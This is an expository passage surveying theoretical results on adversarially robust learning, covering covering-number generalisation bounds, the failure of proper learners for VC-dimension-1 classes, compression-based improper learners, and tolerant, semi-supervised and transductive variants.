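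This method suits attacks with few parameters. For example, four numbers describe an image's rotation and shear. Ten values for each give 10,000 combinations, and the square root of that number's logarithm is only about 3. Mustafa and colleagues describe their generalisation bounds as the first for attacks that do more than add a perturbation to the input. Their bounds also grow only logarithmically with the number of classes, whereas Yin and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers grows faster than linearly.

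For a smooth version of the margin loss, they also prove that the gap shrinks at rate 1/n instead of 1/√n when the training adversarial risk is 0. Adversarially trained networks often come close to 0 training adversarial risk. However, the faster rate roughly squares the complexity term, so it does not help when that term is above 1.

### The uniform covering number

Covering the weights introduces a factor that grows with the width, and covering the perturbations introduces a factor of √D or more. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, reduced both factors to logarithms. They require the list of matrices for each layer to be accurate for every input that could reach that layer, and call the length of the shortest such list the uniform covering number.

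Maurey's sparsification lemma, a sampling argument, keeps the list short. Let a be the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a matrix A. We pick one entry at random, with probability proportional to its absolute value, and form a matrix with a or −a in that position, matching the entry's sign, and zeros elsewhere. The expected value of this random matrix is A. Some average of k such matrices is therefore within a/√k of A in Frobenius norm, and for any input of Euclidean norm b, its output is within ab/√k of A's output.

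The choice of this average depends on A but not on the input, so the adversary cannot spoil the approximation by changing the input. A precision of ε requires k = (ab/ε)² samples. Each sample has at most 2m² possible values, so the logarithm of the list's length is about k log(2m²), where the number of weights appears only inside the logarithm.

Let s_j be the spectral norm of layer j, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a_j the sum of its absolute weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, the resulting bound on the gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

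( (B + r√D) / (γ√n) ) · s₁s₂…s_L · ( Σ (a_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

plus a term √(ln(1/δ)/n) for the chance of an unlucky sample. As in the linear case, the training term counts examples whose worst-case margin is too small. The bound has nearly the same form as the ordinary one of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky.

| Part of the bound | Without an adversary | Under an ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the inputs | B | B + r√D |
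| Stretching by the layers | s₁s₂…s_L | the same |
| Size of a layer's weights, a_j | sum of the lengths of its rows | sum of its absolute weights |
| Explicit dependence on width | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| Dependence on sample size | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Margin γ | on the original inputs | on the worst altered inputs |

The attack changes the length of the inputs only slightly. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has length 27.7. With r = 8/255, r√D is 1.7, so this part of the bound rises by about 6%. Some dependence on r√D is unavoidable when only the product of the spectral norms is limited. Yin and colleagues proved that, if all inputs have length B, the complexity of the worst-case margins is then at least a constant times that product times (B + r√D)/√n.

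The change in a_j can matter more. The bound from Xiao, Sun and colleagues matches the first version of the ordinary bound, which also used the sum of absolute weights. The later version, shown in the table, uses the lengths of the rows and rescales the list to suit the training data, which is not possible when an adversary can change the inputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and weights of equal size, the sum of absolute weights is √512, or about 23, times the sum of the row lengths, although Xiao, Sun and colleagues call the difference minor.

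They conclude that the complexity of ordinary and robust generalisation is nearly identical. Their conclusion concerns upper bounds, and the actual generalisation gaps can differ widely. In one adversarially trained network that Xiao, Fan and colleagues tested, the adversarial gap was 59 points and the ordinary gap was 26. The 6% increase in input size cannot explain the difference. Smaller margins under attack could contribute, but the bounds are too loose to show how much.

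### Why the bounds exceed 1

The 2024 bound is above 1 for any network of realistic size. Rescaling the weights does not help, because the margins change with them. On an unaltered input of length B, the scores of two classes can differ by at most √2·B·s₁s₂…s_L, so no worst-case margin can exceed this. If γ is any larger, every training example counts as a failure and the training term is 1. For a smaller γ, the complexity part of the bound is at least

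( Σ (a_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / √(2n)

before constants and logarithms, which only make it larger. With ten similar layers and 50,000 examples, this is below 1 only if a_j is less than about ten times s_j in every layer. Even a layer that simply copies 512 numbers has a_j = 512 and s_j = 1. For ten layers of 512 × 512 weights with equal sizes and random signs, a_j/s_j is about 5,800 and the expression is about 580. The ordinary bound has the same problem.

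Xiao, Fan and colleagues measured even larger values of the Frobenius-norm bound on trained networks, exceeding 10⁹ for VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. They also proved that, for some activation functions and data sets, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least a constant times (B + r)M₁M₂…M_L/√n. A bound on the complexity of all networks within given Frobenius norms therefore has to contain the product of those norms. Avoiding this product requires more information about the trained network or the training algorithm, which PAC-Bayes and stability bounds use.

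The norms may still indicate which networks will have a larger gap. Across 88 trained models, adversarial training consistently produced a higher ratio of weight norms to margin than ordinary training. Xiao, Fan and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, from 0.001 to 0.009. The gap was smallest at roughly 0.003 to 0.007. Training error rose with the penalty, so shrinking the weights reduced the gap partly by preventing the network from fitting the training data. At 0.009, both training and test error were 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

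### Covering bounds since 2024

Later papers have extended the method to other models and losses, but none removes the basic difficulty with large networks. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) uses covers to bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity of quantum classifiers. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) does the same for networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. It defines the attacked class without a maximum over perturbations, so the ordinary tools apply directly. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) treats a regularised adversarial loss. Its bound for linear classifiers has the best possible dependence on n and the norms, apart from a term of order D.

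Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, returned to counting parameters and asked how many of them are redundant. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 2 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, and so does swapping two units in the same layer. For networks with S parameters of limited size and H hidden units, Deng and colleagues proved that the number of networks in a cover of precision ε grows as

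(1/ε)^(S − H)

and that this exponent is the best possible for a fixed architecture. Swapping units reduces the upper bound further, by a factor equal to the number of possible reorderings. Their covers are accurate at every input in the domain, so they also apply to adversarial training.

The reduction is small for typical networks. With 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and one output, S is 665,089 and H is 1,024. At ε = 0.01, the two symmetries together lower the logarithm of the cover's size by about 0.3%, ignoring constants. The corresponding bound on the gap is of order √((S − H)/n), or about 3.3 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

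## Why minimising training adversarial loss can fail, and a learner that works (2019)

The VC bounds and the weight-norm bounds both use uniform convergence to justify robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). Montasser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every earlier guarantee they knew of for adversarial generalisation used this approach, and they proved that it cannot work for every class of finite VC dimension. RERM and all other proper learners fail on one class of VC dimension 1. They also found an improper learner that succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension, for any perturbation map.

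### Private points inside the perturbation sets

The construction starts with m inputs x₁, …, x_m, all labelled 1, whose perturbation sets U(x_i) do not overlap. The class contains one predictor h_b for every string b of m bits. For each i where b has a 1, h_b outputs 0 at one point in U(x_i) other than x_i, and no other predictor in the class outputs 0 at that point. Everywhere else, h_b outputs 1.

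For m = 2, we can put the inputs at 0 and 10 on a line and let the adversary shift them by up to r = 1.

| Predictor | Private points, where it outputs 0 | Adversarial loss on (0, 1) | Adversarial loss on (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | 0 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 10.2 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₀ | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁₁ | 0.4 and 10.4 | 1 | 1 |

The four predictors produce all four loss patterns, so the adversarial loss class shatters the two examples. For m examples, the adversary can fool h_b on exactly those where b has a 1, so the 2^m predictors produce all 2^m patterns. Without an adversary, the predictors are indistinguishable on these examples because they all label the original inputs correctly.

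The class itself still has VC dimension 1. It cannot shatter two points, because one of the four labellings is always missing:

- If one of the points is not a private point, every predictor labels it 1.
- If both points belong to the same predictor, they always get the same label.
- If they belong to different predictors, no predictor labels both of them 0.

Cullina and colleagues' 2018 example also had VC dimension 1, but it needed more coordinates to shatter more examples. Here one coordinate is enough for any m, because an interval can hold any number of private points.

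As in the earlier example, the problem is still easy, because a learner can return the predictor with no private points, which the adversary can never fool.

### Defeating every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues therefore remove the easy predictors. For a learner that will see n examples, they take 3n inputs and keep only the predictors with exactly n private points, so each remaining predictor is vulnerable at n of the inputs and safe at the other 2n.

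The distribution P is uniform over 2n of the 3n inputs, all labelled 1. One predictor in the class has its private points near the n inputs that P leaves out. This predictor has zero population adversarial risk, so the problem is realisable. Learning is difficult because the learner does not know which inputs P leaves out.

In the smallest case, n = 1, there are three inputs and three predictors, each vulnerable at a different input. P covers two of the inputs, and the learner sees one of them, say x₁. It can reject the predictor that is vulnerable at x₁, but it cannot tell whether the other input in P is x₂ or x₃. If it guesses wrong, its predictor is vulnerable on half of P. Its expected adversarial risk is therefore 1/4.

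The same calculation works for any n. A proper learner must return a predictor that is vulnerable at n inputs, and it does best to choose one whose vulnerable inputs are all outside the sample. Averaged over the distributions that could have produced the sample, each unseen input belongs to P with probability at least 1/2. So on average at least n/2 of the vulnerable inputs are among the 2n that P covers, and the expected population adversarial risk is at least

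(n/2) / (2n) = 1/4

Since this is an average over distributions, at least one of them gives the learner an expected risk of 1/4 or more. If the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability p, its expectation is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. For every proper learner there is therefore a realisable P such that

Pr[ population adversarial risk after n examples > 1/8 ] ≥ 1/7

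No predictor here can have a risk above 1/2, and using this in the last step of the proof strengthens the bound from 1/7 to 1/3.

RERM attains a training adversarial risk of 0 on these samples, so imperfect optimisation does not cause the failure. Montasser points out in the 2023 thesis that a regulariser or a different training loss cannot fix it either if the learner still returns a member of the class.

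The construction also shows that the log k in the bounds for RERM is sometimes unavoidable. With n = 5 there are 15 inputs, and each needs 1,001 private points, so k = 1,002 perturbations per input are enough to make every proper learner that sees five examples fail. In general, the number of examples a proper learner needs can grow in proportion to log k, even when d = 1.

### One class for all sample sizes

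The class built for n examples can be learned from a much larger sample. Once the sample contains all 2n inputs that P covers, only the correct predictor has zero training adversarial risk, so RERM returns it. To show that no sample size is enough, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for n = 1, 2, 3, ... into one class. Each n has its own block of 3n inputs, and no two perturbation sets overlap, either within a block or across blocks.

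Joining the blocks without any other change would make the problem easy, because a predictor built for block 7 would output 1 throughout block 5 and make no errors there, even under attack. The construction therefore requires every predictor to output 0 at the original inputs of all blocks except its own. A predictor from the wrong block then fails on every example, even without an attack.

The joined class still has VC dimension 1. Two original inputs from the same block always get the same label. If they come from different blocks, no predictor labels both of them 1, because each predictor belongs to only one block. Every other kind of pair also lacks one of the four labellings.

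For every n, block n contains a distribution on which the learner fails, so the sample complexity of proper learning is infinite for ε = 1/8 and any δ below 1/7. A PAC guarantee requires a single sample size that is enough for every distribution, and here none exists. Each distribution in the proof covers only finitely many inputs, though, so RERM succeeds on it once the sample is large enough to include them all.

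The perturbation sets in this proof can be ordinary balls, but the predictors, which err only at isolated points, are artificial. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for RERM based on finite VC dimension, but it does not show that adversarially trained networks overfit for this reason. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any particular class of networks has such a gap between proper and improper learning.

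### Why a vote can succeed

In this construction, each private point belongs to only one predictor, so the adversary can fool at most one predictor at each point. Among any three different predictors from the same block, at least two therefore output 1 at every point the adversary can reach within the block. Their majority vote has zero adversarial risk on all the distributions in that block, although no single predictor in the class does.

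In other classes, the predictors may share weak points, so three voters may not be enough. Montasser and colleagues build a larger vote that has zero training adversarial risk but depends on only a few training examples. They adapt a method that Moran and Yehudayoff developed for ordinary loss in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015). The learner is easiest to follow in the realisable case.

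The learner first runs RERM on every subset of s training examples, where s is a constant times d. This gives a pool of at most (en/s)^s predictors. For n = 1,000 and s = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets.

Next, the learner inflates the sample by replacing each training input x with all the points in U(x), each with the label of x. For example, if the training examples are (2, 0) and (8, 1) and r = 1, the inflated sample contains all points from 1 to 3 with label 0 and all points from 7 to 9 with label 1. If two perturbation sets overlap, their examples must have the same label, because some predictor in the class has zero adversarial loss on the sample. A predictor that classifies every point in the inflated sample correctly has zero adversarial loss on the original one.

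### Reducing the inflated sample with the dual class

Boosting needs a finite sample, but the inflated sample is usually infinite. The learner can make it finite by keeping one point for each pattern of errors among the predictors in the pool. This is enough because the final vote uses only those predictors. If exactly the same ones err at two inflated points, any vote among the pool's predictors is either right at both points or wrong at both.

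To count the patterns, Montasser and colleagues swap the roles of inputs and predictors, treating each input z as a function that maps each predictor h to h(z). The VC dimension of these functions is the dual VC dimension d*. It is the largest number of predictors for which every combination of outputs occurs at some input.

For thresholds, d* = 1. With thresholds at 3 and 5, no input makes the threshold at 5 output 1 and the one at 3 output 0. For halfspaces, d* is no larger than d. In the worst case, though, it is exponential in d:

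d* ≤ 2^(d+1) − 1

Patrick Assouad proved this in 1983. Suppose that some 2^(d+1) predictors produce every possible combination of outputs as the input varies. Name each predictor with a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position j, some input makes every predictor output the j-th bit of its name. These d + 1 inputs receive every possible labelling, so the class shatters them, which contradicts its VC dimension of d.

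Some classes attain this limit, so a class with d = 10 can have d* = 2,047.

Applying the Sauer–Shelah lemma to the dual class, Montasser and colleagues find that the number of error patterns is at most

(e²n/d)^(d·d*)

up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is finite for every perturbation map, even if each U(x) is infinite.

### Boosting and thinning out the vote

Boosting combines many moderately accurate predictors into an accurate vote. After each round, it gives more weight to the points the latest predictor got wrong, as the algorithm of Feige and colleagues does. To run boosting on the reduced sample, the learner needs to find, for each set of weights, a predictor in the pool with weighted error below 1/3.

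The pool always contains a predictor with weighted error below 1/3. By the ordinary PAC bounds, there is a set of at most s inflated points such that every predictor in the class that fits them has weighted error below 1/3. Each of these points came from a training example. RERM, run on those training examples, returns a predictor that is correct on all their perturbations, including the chosen points, so its weighted error is below 1/3. This predictor is in the pool because the learner ran RERM on every subset of size s.

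The number of rounds is of order log(number of points), or d·d*·log(n/d). After these rounds, at every point of the reduced sample, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are correct. The same then holds at every point of the inflated sample, so their majority vote has zero training adversarial risk.

This vote depends on too many training examples. Each predictor in it comes from about d examples, so the total is of order d²·d*·log(n/d). For d = 10, d* = 2,047 and n = 1,000,000 training examples, this is 2.4 million ignoring constants, more than the whole sample.

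Moran and Yehudayoff's technique makes the vote smaller. Draw N predictors at random from the boosted list. By uniform convergence for the dual class, an N of order d* is enough to keep the share of correct predictors at every input within 1/18 of its value in the full list. Since

5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2

and the change is strictly less than 1/18, more than half of the N predictors are still correct everywhere on the inflated sample. A union bound over the sample would have required N to grow with n. The thinned vote depends on only about d·d* training examples, or 20,470 in the example above.

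### The compression bound

Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression in 1986 for learners whose output depends on only a few training examples. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the points labelled 1. At most four of those points, one for each side, are enough to reconstruct the rectangle.

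Suppose that q training examples, taken in a certain order, determine a predictor with zero training adversarial risk. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such predictor satisfies

population adversarial risk ≤ ( q ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − q)

For any fixed choice of q positions in the sample, the predictor depends only on the examples in those positions, so the other n − q examples act as a fresh test set. If the predictor's population adversarial risk is above ε, the chance that it makes no errors on this test set is at most (1 − ε)^(n−q). There are n^q ways to choose the positions, and a union bound over them gives the result. The argument is the same for adversarial loss as for ordinary loss.

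With q = 20,470, a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the risk is 29%. Setting q to a constant times d·d* and solving for n gives a sample size of order

(d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

| Part of the bound | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| d | The training examples behind each predictor in the vote |
| d* | The number of predictors left after thinning |
| 1/ε | The fresh examples needed to expose a risk above ε |
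| log(d·d*/ε) | The n^q ways to choose which examples determine the vote |
| log(1/δ)/ε | The allowance for an unlucky sample |

Ignoring constants, for d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the ordinary realisable rate gives about 1,300 examples. This formula gives about 92,000 if d* is also 10, and about 30 million if d* is 2,047. Expressed in terms of d alone, the bound is exponential.

When each U(x) has at most k members, the learner does not need the dual class. The inflated sample then has at most nk points, so boosting takes about log(nk) rounds and the vote depends on about d·log(nk) training examples. This gives a rate of about d·log k/ε, with some further logarithms, which is no better than RERM's. The d·d* bound does not depend on k, and the example with private points shows that no bound independent of k can hold for proper learners.

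The learner is computationally impractical for all but tiny problems. It calls RERM on the order of n^d times, and the boosting step takes time and memory of order n^(d·d*). Montasser and colleagues conceded that it might not be practical and suggested exploring bagging, which trains predictors on random parts of the sample and combines their outputs by vote. The 2026 proofs use bagging to remove the factor d* from the sample size.

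In 2019, a better compression scheme seemed another possible way to remove this factor. For ordinary loss, the size of Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme was exponential in d for the worst classes, and nobody knew whether a polynomial size was possible. Cai and colleagues showed in November 2026 that it is, with a scheme of order d² log² d that a team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found autonomously. The new scheme does not immediately give a robust learner, because on the inflated sample it would store altered inputs, and the compression bound counts only choices of training examples.

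### From the realisable to the agnostic case

If no predictor in the class has zero adversarial risk, boosting on the whole sample can fail. David, Moran and Yehudayoff dealt with the same difficulty for ordinary loss in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (2016). They keep only the examples that the best predictor in the class labels correctly, and compress those. Montasser and colleagues adapt this to adversarial loss:

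1. Run RERM on the full sample and keep the examples on which its predictor withstands every perturbation. The kept examples are realisable.
2. Take a learner for the realisable case that achieves ε = δ = 1/3, and let n₀ be the number of examples it needs. For any weights on the kept examples, some choice of n₀ of them leads this learner to a predictor with weighted adversarial risk of at most 1/3.
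3. Boost these predictors for 1 + 48 ln n rounds. On every kept example, more than half of them then withstand the whole of U(x), so their majority does too.

The vote can fail only on the discarded examples, where RERM's predictor also fails. Its training adversarial risk is therefore no higher than the lowest in the class. It depends on n₀(1 + 48 ln n) training examples at most, and a version of the compression bound that uses Hoeffding's inequality limits its generalisation gap. The resulting agnostic sample size is of order

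(n₀/ε²) log²(n₀/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε²

For the 2019 learner, n₀ is of order d·d*·log(d·d*). The reduction works with any realisable learner and requires only constant accuracy from it, so a smaller n₀ directly improves the agnostic bound. The factor 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

The constants are large. With a million training examples, the learner runs 664 rounds. Even if n₀ were only 100, the vote could depend on about 66,000 examples, and the bound on the gap would be 70 percentage points.

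The reduction also requires each loss to be 0 or 1, because it divides the sample into successes and failures. *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* shows that with three possible loss values, a class can have a compression scheme for the realisable case but none for the agnostic case.

### The robust shattering dimension

Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. For example, the class of all binary functions on an infinite set of inputs has infinite VC dimension. But if the adversary can replace any input with any other, only the two constant predictors can classify an example correctly under attack, and in the realisable case one example is enough to identify the correct predictor.

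Montasser's thesis has a less extreme example, which uses halfspaces through the origin and inputs with infinitely many coordinates. The VC dimension is again infinite, but if the adversary has unlimited control over all but D coordinates, the learner can ignore the controlled ones and needs only on the order of D examples for a fixed accuracy.

A lower bound on the sample size must therefore depend on U as well as the class. One candidate is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of labels, with each label holding across the input's entire perturbation set. This number must be finite for robust learning to be possible, but a finite value does not guarantee it.

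To see why, take the inputs 1 and 3 on a line with r = 1. Their perturbation sets, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, share only the point 2. Suppose every predictor outputs 1 on the rest of the left interval and 0 on the rest of the right one, and the class allows either output at 2. No predictor labels the whole left interval 0 or the whole right interval 1, so neither perturbation set can receive both labels. But whether P contains (1, 1) or (3, 0), the adversary can present the point 2, and a learner that has not seen the example can only guess the correct label there. With infinitely many independent pairs like this one, no sample size is enough, although the candidate measure is 0.

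The robust shattering dimension, written here as d_U, counts such shared points. A class robustly shatters the points u₁, …, u_m if:

- for each i there are two inputs, a_i and b_i, whose perturbation sets both contain u_i, and
- for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_m, a single predictor in the class outputs 1 on all of U(a_i) whenever y_i = 1 and 0 on all of U(b_i) whenever y_i = 0.

The dimension d_U is the largest m for which this is possible. It is at most d, because the predictors in the definition give the points u_i every possible labelling. It equals d when the adversary can do nothing, and 1 for the class of all functions with an all-powerful adversary.

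Montasser and colleagues prove that every learner, proper or improper, needs a sample of at least the following order:

- (d_U + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case
- (d_U + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case

The proof for the realisable case adapts the ordinary lower-bound proof, which uses rare points. For each rare point, a coin toss decides whether P contains a_i with label 1 or b_i with label 0. The adversary presents u_i either way, so a learner that has not seen the example is wrong half the time.

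### The gap left open in 2019

For a fixed δ, these results place the realisable sample complexity between

d_U/ε and 2^(O(d)) · log(1/ε)/ε

up to a constant factor in the lower bound. The two can be infinitely far apart, since d_U can be 1 when d is infinite. Even without an infinite class, the upper bound could be far too high. For d = 10 and the largest possible d*, it is more than 2,000 times the ordinary lower bound of d/ε, before any logarithms.

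Montasser and colleagues asked whether the dependence on d could be linear, and whether a finite d_U is enough for robust learning. They also asked for a learner that calls RERM only a polynomial number of times. In 2022 they found a different dimension that determines exactly which combinations of class and perturbation map are learnable. The 2026 proofs established that the dependence on d is linear.

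## Easier versions of the problem and an optimal learner (2020–2025)

The 2019 learner's general upper bound was exponential in d, and nobody knew whether this exponential dependence came from the problem or only from the proof. Researchers responded by studying easier versions of the problem, in which the learner had a weaker benchmark, extra unlabelled inputs, early access to the test set or a milder loss. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues returned to the original problem and found a learner that is optimal up to constant factors, although they could not determine how its sample size depends on d.

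### Competing at a larger radius

The radius r is usually a rough guess at how far an input can move before its true label changes. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore relaxed the benchmark. The adversary still moves inputs by up to r, but the learner only has to match the best predictor at the larger radius (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. If R_s(h) is the population adversarial risk at radius s, the learner must return ĥ with

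R_r(ĥ) ≤ R_(1+γ)r(h) + ε for every h in the class

How much this weakens the guarantee depends on the data. Suppose again that inputs labelled 0 are uniform over 0 to 4, inputs labelled 1 are uniform over 7 to 11, and r = 1. Some threshold protects every input at any radius below 1.5, so a tolerance γ below 0.5 does not weaken the guarantee. With γ = 1, the lowest risk at radius 2 is 1/8. The guarantee then allows a risk of 1/8 + ε at radius 1, even though some threshold has zero risk at that radius.

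Tolerance helps because it lets the learner smooth away isolated errors. The learner can smooth its predictor h by giving each point z the majority label of h over the ball of radius γr around z. If the smoothed predictor errs at some z within r of x, then h errs on at least half of that small ball. The small ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and, in D-dimensional Euclidean space, fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^D of it. The adversary can therefore exploit only errors that fill at least a minimum fraction of the large ball, and a finite set of points can detect errors of that size. Smoothing removes the private points in the 2019 construction because they have no volume.

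The first learner of Ashtiani and colleagues, which resembles methods already in use, moves each training input to a random point in its large ball, trains any ordinary learner on the moved inputs, and smooths the result. If the trained predictor has error ε₀ on randomly moved inputs, then by Markov's inequality it misclassifies more than a share λ of the large ball for at most a fraction ε₀/λ of inputs. When λ is a third of the small ball's share of the large ball, smoothing corrects all the other inputs. The ordinary learner must therefore reach error λε instead of ε, which multiplies its sample size by 3(1 + 1/γ)^D. For γ = 1, this factor is 12 in two dimensions and 3,072 in ten.

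Without tolerance, the method can fail even on a line. Suppose half of P is on −1 with label 0 and half is on 1 with label 1, and the adversary can move inputs by any distance below 1. Only the threshold at exactly 0 withstands the attack, and every other threshold has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2. But randomly moved inputs almost never land on 0, so the method has no data that single out this threshold.

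A second learner in the same paper avoids the exponential factor by boosting. The error of a boosted vote falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so after about 18 ln(2n/λ) rounds the vote is wrong on less than a fraction λ of every large ball around a training input. Smoothing then removes the remaining errors at radius r. For γ = 1, D = 10 and a million examples, boosting takes about 406 rounds. The 2019 learner needed the dual class because its vote had to be correct at every point.

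Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, found that one run of RERM at the larger radius, followed by smoothing, is enough in the realisable case. Their proof places a finite set of points in each large ball, so that any predictor that gives a label to at least a fraction η of the ball also gives it to one of the points. About d/η points are enough, and the learner never needs to find them. The count for finite perturbation sets then applies with k of order d/η, so log k is about log d + D log(1 + 1/γ).

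In the agnostic case, the predictor with the lowest training risk over the full balls may not have the lowest risk over the finite sets. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore run RERM against the points of a fixed grid and give every input the label of its nearest grid point.

| Learner | Condition | Sample size, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Move, train and smooth (2022) | realisable at the larger radius | (1 + 1/γ)^D · (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
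| Boost and smooth (2022) | none | (dD log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| RERM, then smooth (2025) | realisable at the larger radius | (d log d + dD log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| RERM on a grid, then round (2025) | none | (dD log(1 + 1/γ) + dD log D + log(1/δ))/ε² |

All four bounds are linear in d, but unlike the 2019 bound, they depend on D. For d = 10, D = 10 and γ = 1, the sum d ln d + dD ln(1 + 1/γ) is about 92, while d·d* can be 20,470. For CIFAR-10 images, where D is 3,072, the same sum is about 21,300. At this value of D, tolerance brings no improvement for d = 10, even though setting γ = 1 doubles the benchmark radius.

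### Proper learning with tolerance

The 2025 learner is nearly proper, since it returns a smoothed copy of one predictor from the class. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that a tolerant learner cannot always be fully proper, even when the perturbation sets are balls. They replace each private point in the 2019 construction with an infinite sequence of private points that converges to the original input. The class still has VC dimension 1, and the adversary can now fool the predictor at any radius. The predictor's risk is therefore the same at radius r as at (1 + γ)r, so tolerance does not help a proper learner and the 2019 argument still applies.

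Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, exclude such predictors by assumption. They call a class regular if, for some fixed α > 0, every point lies in a ball of radius α on which the predictor is constant. Halfspaces and classes with smooth enough boundaries are regular. For a regular class, a version of RERM is a proper tolerant learner for any perturbation sets of bounded diameter, with a sample size of order dD/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

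This version enlarges every perturbation set by a random distance s, up to the tolerance, before minimising the training risk. The proof approximates each enlarged set by finitely many points, which is accurate only up to a small change in s. The argument therefore works only if the lowest training risk does not jump near s. That risk can rise by at most 1 in total as s increases, so a random s is unlikely to be near a large jump.

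Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that proper learning can fail for halfspaces without tolerance. They take halfspaces whose boundaries pass within a distance W of the origin, in two or more dimensions, and a sphere of radius slightly more than W. Every such halfspace assigns label 1 to part of the sphere. They divide the sphere into pieces, one for each way to choose n inputs out of 3n. All the inputs have label 0, and the adversary can move an input to any piece whose n chosen inputs include it. So any halfspace the learner returns is vulnerable at n inputs or more, as in the 2019 construction. These perturbation sets are highly artificial, and RERM works for halfspaces when the sets are ordinary balls.

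### Unlabelled inputs

In the two-Gaussian model, unlabelled inputs could replace most of the labelled ones. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, proved that this is also true without assumptions about the distribution.

In the earlier example with the inputs 1 and 3, the adversary can move either input to the point 2, and the correct label there depends on which of them P produces. Labels add no information, because every predictor labels 1 as 1 and 3 as 0. But a single unlabelled draw of the input 1 shows that the correct label at 2 is 1.

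The number of labels a learner needs depends on what Attias and colleagues call the VC_U dimension, the largest number of inputs whose whole perturbation sets the class can label in every combination. This is the candidate measure that the example above ruled out for supervised learning. VC_U never exceeds the robust shattering dimension d_U. With infinitely many pairs like 1 and 3, VC_U is 0 and d_U is infinite.

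Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each predictor, mark every input whose perturbation set receives both labels as undefined, and count it as an error. The resulting class has VC dimension VC_U. Learn it from the labelled examples under ordinary loss.
2. Use the predictor from step 1 to label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Run a supervised agnostic robust learner on these inputs and their guessed labels.

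In the realisable case, the first predictor has ordinary error at most ε/3. It may be far from robust, but the algorithm uses it only to guess labels. The best predictor in the class then has adversarial risk at most ε/3 with respect to the guessed labels, and the robust learner adds at most another ε/3. Measuring the risk against the true labels instead adds at most ε/3 more, for a total of at most ε.

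If the lowest adversarial risk in the class is η > 0, the guessed labels can be wrong on a fraction η of inputs. This error counts twice in the bound, so the final guarantee is 3η + ε. The table omits logarithms and the terms for δ.

| Target for the adversarial risk | Labelled examples | All examples, labelled or not |
|---|---|---|
| ε in the realisable case: enough | VC_U/ε | d·d*/ε |
| ε in the realisable case: necessary | VC_U/ε | d_U/ε |
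| 3η + ε in the agnostic case: enough | VC_U/ε² | d·d*/ε² |
| η + ε in the agnostic case: necessary | d_U/ε² | d_U/ε² |

The exponential factor d* now affects only the number of unlabelled inputs. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, at most about 1,000 labels are needed, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the worst-case number of unlabelled inputs is about 2 million. A better supervised learner in step 3 would directly reduce that number.

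Unlabelled data helps less in the agnostic case. A learner needs d_U/ε² labels to get within ε of η, even if it knows the distribution of inputs exactly. For some classes, no learner can guarantee an error below 3η/2 using a number of labels proportional to VC_U. Attias and colleagues left the best achievable multiple of η open. They also showed that the learner must still be improper for some classes, although in the realisable case a proper learner is enough if it knows the distribution of inputs.

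Adding tolerance gives a simpler algorithm. In the realisable case, Ashtiani and colleagues (2025) try every labelling of the unlabelled inputs, run RERM on each, and keep the predictors that withstand every perturbation. They use the labelled examples only to choose among these predictors.

### A test set known in advance

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, study a learner that receives n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. The adversary has already altered the test inputs, and may have altered the training inputs too. The learner only has to label these test inputs.

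For balls of radius r, the learner looks for a predictor in the class that meets two conditions. It must give the correct label to every point within r of each training input it received, and it must be constant within r of each test input it received. Some predictor can do this whenever the class has zero adversarial risk at radius 2r. With probability at least 1 − δ, any such predictor mislabels at most a fraction

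( d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ) / n

of the altered test inputs. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.5%. If no predictor has zero risk at radius 2r, the bound becomes twice the lowest risk at that radius plus a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

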